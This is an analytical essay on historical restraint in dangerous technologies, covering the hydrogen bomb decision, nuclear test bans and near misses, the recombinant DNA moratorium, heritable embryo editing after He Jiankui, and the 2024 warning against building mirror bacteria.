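The benefits of preventing a catastrophe are also hard to observe. Suppose a technology has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and a rule removes the danger completely. Even without the rule, there would be a 98% chance of no disaster over 20 years. A study of those years would probably find lost products and no sign of a benefit, even if the rule was well worth having.

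Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger. Jones uses figures of $40,000 for yearly consumption and $10 million for the value of a life. With those figures, a permanent 2.2% loss of consumption costs a person $880 a year, or about $35,000 over 40 years without discounting. A restraint that cost as much as the French duties did in lost innovation would be worthwhile if it reduced each person's risk of dying in a catastrophe over those 40 years by more than 0.35 percentage points. Studies of innovation can help to estimate the cost, but the estimate of the reduction in risk has to come from evidence about the particular technology.

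## Nuclear weapons

Governments left an unusually full record of why they built nuclear weapons, because officials and scientists argued about it in writing and much of that writing is now public. The returns they hoped for were almost entirely military and political. At several points, influential people proposed stopping.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse atoms in the air or the sea and start a reaction that consumed the whole atmosphere, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023). Emil Konopinski studied the problem at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory in New Mexico, and found before the first test that such a reaction could not happen. LA-602, a 1946 report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, sets out the argument.

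The three physicists compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. In air that is hot enough, nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy, but electrons radiate energy away, and cold air is too transparent to trap it. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated layer gains energy faster than it loses it. Where the physicists lacked data, they assumed the most dangerous value. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature. Heating enough air to that temperature would require well over a thousand tonnes of bomb material to split completely, while the first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

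LA-602's main finding, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, is that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", but the report does not give a probability. It also recommends further work because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

The often-repeated figure of "three in a million" comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime project. In an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had proved greater than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical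 work at Los Alamos, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton did say it and thought a risk of that size was about the most he could accept.

Compton's threshold, a three in a million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, equals about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more people than that on an average day, so someone who believed the bomb would shorten the war could defend the threshold. The defense is much weaker if the loss of all later generations also counts. Kent calculates that a risk limit consistent with ordinary radiation safety policy would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without valuing future lives.

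### After Germany dropped out

Many Manhattan Project scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944, Allied investigators learned from documents captured in Strasbourg that Germany was far from building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos that December and was the only scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience.

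Rotblat later wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Saving American lives was a serious reason to continue, but most of them had joined for a different reason, and the government never formally reconsidered the project when that reason disappeared.

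By 1945 the project also had a political deadline. President Truman was due to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam on July 17. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) explains that if the first test, called Trinity, had been postponed, he would have begun the talks without knowing whether he had a working weapon. In the hours before the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. The test took place on July 16, the day before the talks were due to begin.

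### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected. Some officials wanted to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", in which an atomic bomb would ignite fusion fuel. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers what to do.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, put the chance of developing a hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even. Its members warned that the bomb's power had no limit, because adding more of its cheap fuel would make a larger explosion. They knew of no peaceful use for it. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build it, but they disagreed about the terms on which the United States should forgo it.

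Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought other countries could probably detect a violation without inspectors, since nobody could develop the weapon without testing it.

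The five members of the Commission were also divided. Its chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman their views in November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. Lilienthal thought the weapon would add nothing to American strength and would damage the country's policy of seeking peace. Henry Smyth pointed out that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, which is the argument for waiting.

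| Adviser | Recommendation | If the Soviet Union built the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer and five others | Never build it | Rely on atomic bombs |
| Fermi and Rabi | Renounce it and seek a mutual pledge | Detect the test and rely on atomic bombs |
| Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth | Do not build it now | Smyth would review the decision if talks failed |
| Dean and Strauss | Try secret talks, then build it if they fail | Have a matching weapon |
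| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Find out whether it is feasible | Avoid being without one |

### The arguments for building it

Lewis Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that the United States should never be less well armed than a possible enemy. He did not expect "a government of atheists" to give up the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds. If the United States alone renounced it, he wrote, the Soviet Union would likely be the only country to have it. Gordon Dean, the other member of the Atomic Energy Commission who favored developing the bomb, thought that would shake the confidence of America's friends in Western Europe.

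The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The United States Military Position* (1949) calls sole Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb "intolerable" and predicts that American restraint would not stop other countries from developing it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, also wrote to Truman urging him to build the bomb.

These arguments compare a world where both countries have the bomb with one where only the Soviet Union does. They are strong against unconditional renunciation but much weaker against Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which aimed to keep both countries from building the bomb and would have let the United States resume work if it detected a Soviet test. The Joint Chiefs' memorandum does not discuss a mutual pledge.

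On January 31, 1950, Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In private, he gave Lilienthal a narrower instruction, to have the Atomic Energy Commission find out whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible (*Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). By March he had approved preparations to produce it in quantity.

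The United States had one more chance to stop before the first hydrogen bomb test. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during World War II, urged the government to postpone the test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would conduct one. The United States went ahead on November 1, three days before Dwight Eisenhower was elected president. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

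Oppenheimer had changed his mind by then. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, he did so after Teller's work in 1951 showed how to build the bomb, largely because he considered a Soviet bomb inevitable. In his 1975 article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, however, the weapons physicist Herbert York judged that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He argued that the United States could have waited at little risk, because it had a large atomic arsenal and could have caught up quickly after a Soviet test.

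Soviet evidence suggests that the USSR would not have matched American restraint. Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness. This undermines the hope that an American halt would set an example, but not York's argument, which does not depend on Soviet restraint.

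### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo test took place on March 1, 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had left a lithium reaction out of their model, and the explosion reached 15 megatons, two and a half times their best estimate.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and treated lithium-7, more than half of the total, as almost inert. But very fast neutrons also break lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron. The extra tritium produced more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel, which created much of the fallout.

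The designers' range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed for uncertainty about the reactions in their model, but not for the possibility that the model left one out. LA-602 also lacked measurements of its key reaction, but it assumed the reaction would happen as readily as seemed physically possible. If the Bravo designers had made the same assumption about lithium-7, they would have expected a much larger explosion.

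Hours before the Bravo test, commanders learned in a weather briefing that the winds had become less favorable, but they went ahead. Fallout reached inhabited islands, including Rongelap, whose people waited about two days for evacuation while many developed burns and radiation sickness. It also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat. The test made fallout a worldwide political issue and greatly strengthened the campaign for a test ban.

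### The failure of the Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt at restraint came in June 1946, when the United States still had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. It would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

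The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban and destroy the weapons before discussing controls. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet proposal would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

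The plan for international control of atomic energy might have failed even with a better sequence of steps, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb program in August 1945 and may have preferred a race to a mutual halt. By 1949, Henry Smyth of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission thought the Soviet bomb had made the plan outdated and wanted a new approach.

### What the test bans and the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved

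The later agreements required less. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed a moratorium on testing from late 1958 until the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961. In 1963 the three countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such explosions from a distance, so the treaty did not need inspectors.

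The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned all but underground nuclear tests, greatly reduced fallout, although France kept testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to slow weapons development, because well over a thousand tests followed underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits underground tests too, but it has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025.

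The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire them, accepted inspections and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine now. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

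The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have built nuclear weapons. American and Soviet protection gave many allies less need for a bomb, and both superpowers pressed smaller countries not to build one. The treaty helped by letting countries check that their neighbors were not getting ahead of them.

Its members with nuclear weapons have done less to keep their side of the bargain. The world had roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives these estimates for January 2026:

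- The total was 12,187 warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement.
- About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use.
- Missiles and aircraft carried 4,012 of those.
- Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects the total number of nuclear warheads to start rising because countries are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) urged members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to address the broken promise of disarmament.

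### The benefits that test bans were supposed to cost

Opponents of a test ban argued in the 1950s that it would block useful innovation. In June 1957, Edward Teller and two colleagues told Eisenhower that several more years of testing would give them "clean" bombs with almost no fallout, and that a ban would therefore leave the world with dirtier weapons. They and others also promised that nuclear explosions would serve peaceful purposes by digging harbors and canals and freeing natural gas trapped in rock. The United States set up Project Plowshare that year to develop these uses.

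Project Plowshare, the US program to develop civilian uses for nuclear explosions, carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973 and produced nothing that anyone used commercially. A 1962 test in Nevada dug a crater about 390 meters wide but spread fallout across several states. A plan to blast a harbor in Alaska collapsed after local people and biologists objected. Three experiments released natural gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no utility would sell it.

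The 1963 treaty is part of the reason no canals were dug, because it forbids explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. But a US commission that studied a new canal across Central America also concluded in 1970 that nuclear excavation was not yet technically feasible. The treaty did not prevent the gas experiments, which took place deep underground, but they failed anyway.

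The Soviet program was larger, with more than 100 explosions by 1988. Engineers used some of them to seal runaway gas wells and map deep rock layers, but these benefits were far smaller than the promised ones. The idea of peaceful nuclear explosions also gave India cover for its first nuclear test, in 1974, which it described as peaceful.

### Deterrence and the near misses

Some people defend building nuclear weapons by arguing that they prevented a third world war. The great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945 and have not fought each other on that scale since. A leader who expects nuclear retaliation has a reason not to start such a war. Skeptics credit other causes, such as the memory of 1945, alliances and trade. Nuclear states have also still fought each other, and SIPRI's director cited the conflict between India and Pakistan as a challenge to the logic of deterrence.

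Even if the weapons did prevent large wars, they were worth having only if the risk they added was small enough. Suppose that without them there would be a 2% chance each year of a war that killed 70 million people, or 1.4 million expected deaths. Suppose that the weapons prevent every such war but create a yearly chance p of a nuclear war that would kill 2 billion. They save lives on balance if

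p × 2 billion < 1.4 million, so p < 0.07%.

That is about one chance in 1,400 per year. Two rival countries have had the bomb since 1949, and 77 years without a nuclear war rule out only a yearly risk above about 4%. That record therefore cannot show that the risk was low enough.

Near misses provide more evidence:

- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence, and a later government review found that a single switch had prevented an explosion.
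- On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signaling charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered his men to prepare it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it.
- In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack.
- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and was right.

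Defenders of deterrence answer that in each case a safeguard or a person worked as intended. Some of the stories are also less alarming than they sound. The submarine account relies heavily on one man's memory, and Petrov could not have launched anything himself.

If there were ten incidents of this kind and each had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the average risk was about 0.13% a year, nearly twice the break-even figure. If each had a 0.1% chance, the risk was about 0.013% a year, well below break-even. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. A country can deter an attack with fewer warheads and without keeping them ready to launch within minutes, so the benefits of deterrence do not by themselves justify the high alert that made false alarms so dangerous.

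### US-Russian limits after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to DW. Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never replied. The treaty's expiration left the world's two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

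President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, which refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported informal deal in which the United States and Russia would avoid drastic steps for six months, a period that ended in August. In late September, the Kremlin complained that talks should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

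On November 19 Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Verification under New START had broken down before the treaty's limits expired. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

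### Which forms of risk discounting occurred

The belief that stopping alone would be useless was the main reason the hydrogen bomb program continued. Stalin probably would not have stopped in response, but the belief led to risk discounting when officials gave little weight to the danger of both sides having the weapon. The Joint Chiefs wrote that military considerations "decisively outweigh" the moral and social objections, but gave no estimate of how likely a thermonuclear war was or how many people it would kill.

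People at the test sites bore the losses but had no say in the testing. In a later agreement, the United States gave the Marshall Islands a $150 million fund to settle claims from its tests there. A tribunal set up under the same agreement awarded more than $2 billion in damages, most of which remains unpaid.

Unlike Bravo's designers, who underestimated a danger, experts overestimated some dangers of nuclear weapons. In early November 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission warned that perhaps ten hydrogen bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. Just over two weeks later, Strauss reported that new studies had raised the estimate to many hundreds.

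Scope neglect explains little about the 1950 decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, since both supporters and opponents plainly described its destructive power. Strauss, for example, called the bomb horrible but still wanted it. If Buck reported him correctly, Compton went further than any of them in weighing danger by naming in advance a probability of catastrophe at which he would have stopped.

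## Gene editing and engineered organisms

Biologists have several times agreed to hold back work they could have done, which governments with nuclear programs seldom did. The biologists were usually giving up less, since few of them expected a military advantage and they could often get the same benefit another way.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, such as a virus and a bacterium. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumors in rodents, and colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment.

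In April 1974 Berg and a small group met at MIT and drafted an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which *Science* published that July. They asked researchers everywhere to stop the experiments that seemed most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumor viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

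About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that a few kinds of experiment should be deferred. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into detailed guidelines for the researchers it funded.

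The danger soon looked smaller than many had feared. Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not easily become an epidemic germ. In 1979 government scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus almost never infected mice. The NIH loosened its rules that year, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt.

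### What the pause delayed

The moratorium lasted seven months, and almost two years passed between the letter and the guidelines. These restrictions do not seem to have much delayed the first major medical product, human insulin made by bacteria. Genentech and its partners produced it in 1978, and US regulators approved it in 1982. Genentech's team built the insulin genes from chemicals, which let it avoid the strictest rules. A rival team at Harvard used natural human DNA, so it had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where contamination ruined the result.

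Cancer research probably lost more, because the rules were strictest for tumor viruses. James Watson, who signed the letter, came to regret the episode partly for this reason. Nobody has a good estimate of how much was lost.

The moratorium gave biologists time to agree on precautions before hundreds of laboratories took up the technique. It produced little evidence about the hazards, most of which came later from experiments that the guidelines allowed. These experiments let biologists learn on a small scale, in conditions where a mistake was less likely to spread.

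### Keeping the questions narrow

At the start of the Asilomar meeting, the biologist David Baltimore told participants to leave aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg later defended the narrow agenda, saying that the safety question was urgent and the meeting lasted only a few days.

Participants also appear to have wanted to keep control. Toward the end of the meeting, lawyers warned them that they could face ruinous lawsuits and government intervention, which helped win over scientists who had resisted any rules. When Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, biologists lobbied hard against them, and none passed. Lack of time, which explains the 1975 agenda, does not explain this lobbying. The historian Susan Wright has argued that treating the issue as a technical problem of containment kept the decisions in scientists'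 hands.

Asilomar's omission of weapons proved serious. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building a large secret program to apply genetic engineering to germ warfare, and safety rules for American university laboratories could not restrain that program.

### Editing patients and editing embryos

The gene-editing method CRISPR, which spread quickly after 2012, uses a short strand of RNA to guide a cutting protein to a matching stretch of DNA. The cell repairs the cut, and the repair disables or changes the gene. Doctors can edit a patient's body cells, such as blood or liver cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable editing alters an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so the resulting person carries the change in most or all cells and can pass it on.

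Embryo editing has two main technical hazards. The editing protein may cut a similar sequence elsewhere in the genome, causing an off-target change. If it acts after the embryo has begun to divide, it may also miss some cells or edit them differently from others, a result called mosaicism.

Both hazards are harder to check for in an embryo. For a blood disease, doctors can edit cells outside the body and test a large sample before returning them, but an embryo can spare only a few cells. If a fifth of an embryo's cells carry a harmful change, a test of five cells chosen at random would miss it about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real miss rate may be higher, because clinics usually take cells from the part that becomes the placenta.

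A faulty heritable edit could ruin a life, but it would not spread like an infection. If each carrier has one edited copy of the gene and two children, on average one child will inherit the edit, so the expected number of carriers stays at about one per generation. Heritable editing would become a catastrophic risk only if very many parents chose the same faulty edit, whether on their own or under pressure from governments or fashion.

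### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. The stated aim was to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). The editing targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but fertility clinics can already prevent transmission from a father by washing his sperm. The editing therefore exposed the girls to a large risk for a small benefit. Neither girl received the exact natural mutation that protects some people, and the data showed signs of mosaicism, meaning that not all of their cells carried the same edits.

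He Jiankui spoke of sparing families the stigma of HIV. He also admired Robert Edwards, who faced fierce criticism before the first IVF birth in 1978 and later won a Nobel Prize. A Chinese court concluded that He Jiankui had acted for fame and profit.

Oversight of He Jiankui's experiment failed at nearly every stage. China's 2003 guidelines prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos but set no clear penalty. Investigators found that his team had forged an ethics approval and sent other people to take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive fathers, whom the rules excluded from fertility treatment. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine development. Several American scientists had heard about the plan or the pregnancy, but none raised the alarm publicly. The case also fits the unilateralist's curse, since one optimist could act even though many equally skilled people held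 back.

He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for illegal medical practice. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the legal scholar Hank Greely, reports that He Jiankui is free and doing gene-editing research again, without government support.

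### Two calls for a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. Countries would promise to allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, assessed the risks and benefits openly and found broad support among its people. Laboratory research on embryos could continue. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, strongly backed the plan, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*.

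Opponents of a moratorium mostly agreed that clinics should not yet edit embryos. Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, preferred strict rules to a halt that might have no clear end. Baltimore, who had helped organize the 1974 pause, thought a moratorium would be too rigid for a fast-moving field. Others pointed out that existing guidelines had not stopped He Jiankui. A pledge between governments would not have stopped him either, since he was willing to forge documents. But a clear rule with a place to report violations might have led the people who knew about his plans to speak up.

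Governments never adopted the global moratorium, though many had their own bans. In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. They found no country that expressly permitted it.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two similar bodies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They gave three reasons (ISCT, 2025): there is too little evidence that it is safe, few patients would need it as other therapies advance, and there is no ethical consensus. The groups represent companies and researchers who treat patients, so they have a commercial interest in protecting their field from a scandal about edited babies.

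Their claim about need is still strong for single-gene diseases. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene, each embryo has a 25% chance of inheriting the disease. With five embryos, the chance that at least one is free of the disease is 1 − 0.25⁵, or about 99.9%, and a clinic can find that embryo by testing. Editing would mainly help the rare couples whose children would all inherit a disease, and those who produce very few embryos. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, repeat the case for waiting at least ten years and also fear that editing could revive eugenics and widen inequality.

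### The embryo-editing companies

Several American startups disagree:

- Cathy Tie founded a company called Manhattan Project in 2025. She told NPR (2025) that the name was deliberate, because ending genetic disease was a mission on the scale of the original. The company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, has closed. Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, in March 2026 and promised that an independent ethics board would oversee its research.
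- Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, argues that treating an adult who is already ill usually cannot reverse the damage, as Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, reports.
- Bootstrap Bio was seeking investors in June 2025. It hopes to eliminate inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025).

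None of the three has announced a pregnancy. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin Genomics was still testing its method on cells in September 2026. Base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA, fixes some mutations in human embryos but creates others, according to a *Chemical & Engineering News* report that ISCT highlighted in June 2026.

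US law is a further obstacle, but a fragile one. Since 2015 Congress has kept the drug regulator from considering trials with edited embryos through a budget provision that it must renew every year. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie has suggested relying on state "Right to Try" laws, which aim to give patients access to unapproved treatments.

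Tie has also claimed that "There is no way to stop this," a quote that Kleeman (2026) used as the headline of a profile. This familiar argument, that others will go on anyway, is weaker for embryo editing than for weapons, because a second company that edits embryos adds risk for its own patients without making the first company's patients any safer.

### Therapies that grew in the meantime

The restraint on editing embryos did not extend to the rest of the field. Britain approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR treatment, in November 2023, and the United States followed a few weeks later. To treat sickle cell disease with Casgevy, doctors take blood stem cells from a patient, edit them and put them back. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare liver disorder using a base editor they had designed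 specifically for him in about six months.

This counts against the broad claim that a ban on one use will cripple a technology. Embryo and patient editing share most of their tools, but companies could earn money from treating patients without editing embryos. The ban may still have done harm, since embryo editing might by now have helped some couples have a healthy child. Casgevy costs $2.2 million per patient in the United States and requires harsh chemotherapy. If embryo editing became safe, it might spare some people both.

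### The warning about mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use almost only left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be an organism made entirely of the opposite forms. It does not exist, and evolution could not produce it from existing life, but scientists might eventually build a mirror bacterium.

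In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria have evolved to recognize ordinary molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. In the worst case, it would spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) adds that treatments might be developed for people, with great difficulty, but probably not for all the other species at risk.

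The warning carried weight because some of its authors had wanted to build mirror cells. Giving up their own project was better evidence of sincerity than warning about a rival's would have been. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Kate Adamala had worked toward such cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the warning's authors also included recipients of a 2019 US grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy" them.

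They were giving up something that was still years away. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) expect that scientists might create mirror life in ten to 30 years. Doing it within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025).

The returns look small as well. Mirror molecules can make longer-lasting drugs, and a mirror bacterium could produce them cheaply, but WHO expects that chemists could make enough without one. The bacterium's benefit is therefore only the saving over chemical production. If that saving were worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, building the bacterium would be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe were below about 0.1%. Even someone who put the probability at one in 500, or 0.2%,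 should refuse to build it.

Some researchers doubt that the danger is real enough to justify a moratorium this early. Participants in a September 2025 workshop, summarized in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), held a range of views and said that important evidence was missing. For example, they did not know whether a mirror organism could find enough food in nature or how immune systems would respond to it. Researchers could study part of this safely by testing how animals react to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

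### The policy response through 2026

The response so far has mostly been advice. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for a global forum to define red lines well before anyone could build a mirror organism. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium, and two American charities have said they will not fund the work, according to the news site ECOticias. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which has a co-chair from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is preparing recommendations for governments.

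The main dispute is over where restrictions on mirror-life research should begin. The UK government's *Mirror life* separates research on mirror components from research on anything that can reproduce, so that rules for the dangerous work do not stifle useful research. Some scientists want restrictions to begin earlier, at components that would bring a mirror cell much closer. Earlier restrictions would block more useful research but leave more time to react if somebody violates them.

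*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026) argues that rules which tighten as evidence arrives would give little protection, because there may be few reliable warning signs before the first organism exists. It says the United States should promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. Truman rejected this kind of unconditional renunciation for the hydrogen bomb, but it makes more sense for mirror life, because a country's own mirror bacteria would endanger its people without protecting them from anyone else's. The paper warns that a government might still pursue mirror bacteria if it wrongly believed it could control them as a weapon.

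### Smaller returns or better norms

The length of each restraint roughly follows what people stood to gain by breaking it.

| Technology | Main returns | Alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Military advantage, or parity with a rival | Atomic bombs | Built within three years of Truman's decision |
| Recombinant DNA | New drugs, scientific discovery | None for many uses | Seven-month pause, then work under rules |
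| Heritable editing | Healthy children for a few couples, fame | Embryo testing for most couples | Widely banned, one known violator |
| Mirror bacteria | Cheaper mirror molecules | Chemical production | Leading researchers gave up the goal |

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of returns from the effect of norms, and the cases differ in other ways. Mirror life is still out of reach, so restraint in building it hasn't been tested. The recombinant DNA pause suggests how much norms can do when the returns are large. Researchers who could have won a race for discoveries stopped because their colleagues asked them to, but they expected to resume soon. In 2012, flu researchers similarly announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make bird flu more contagious, extended it to about a year, and then went back to work.

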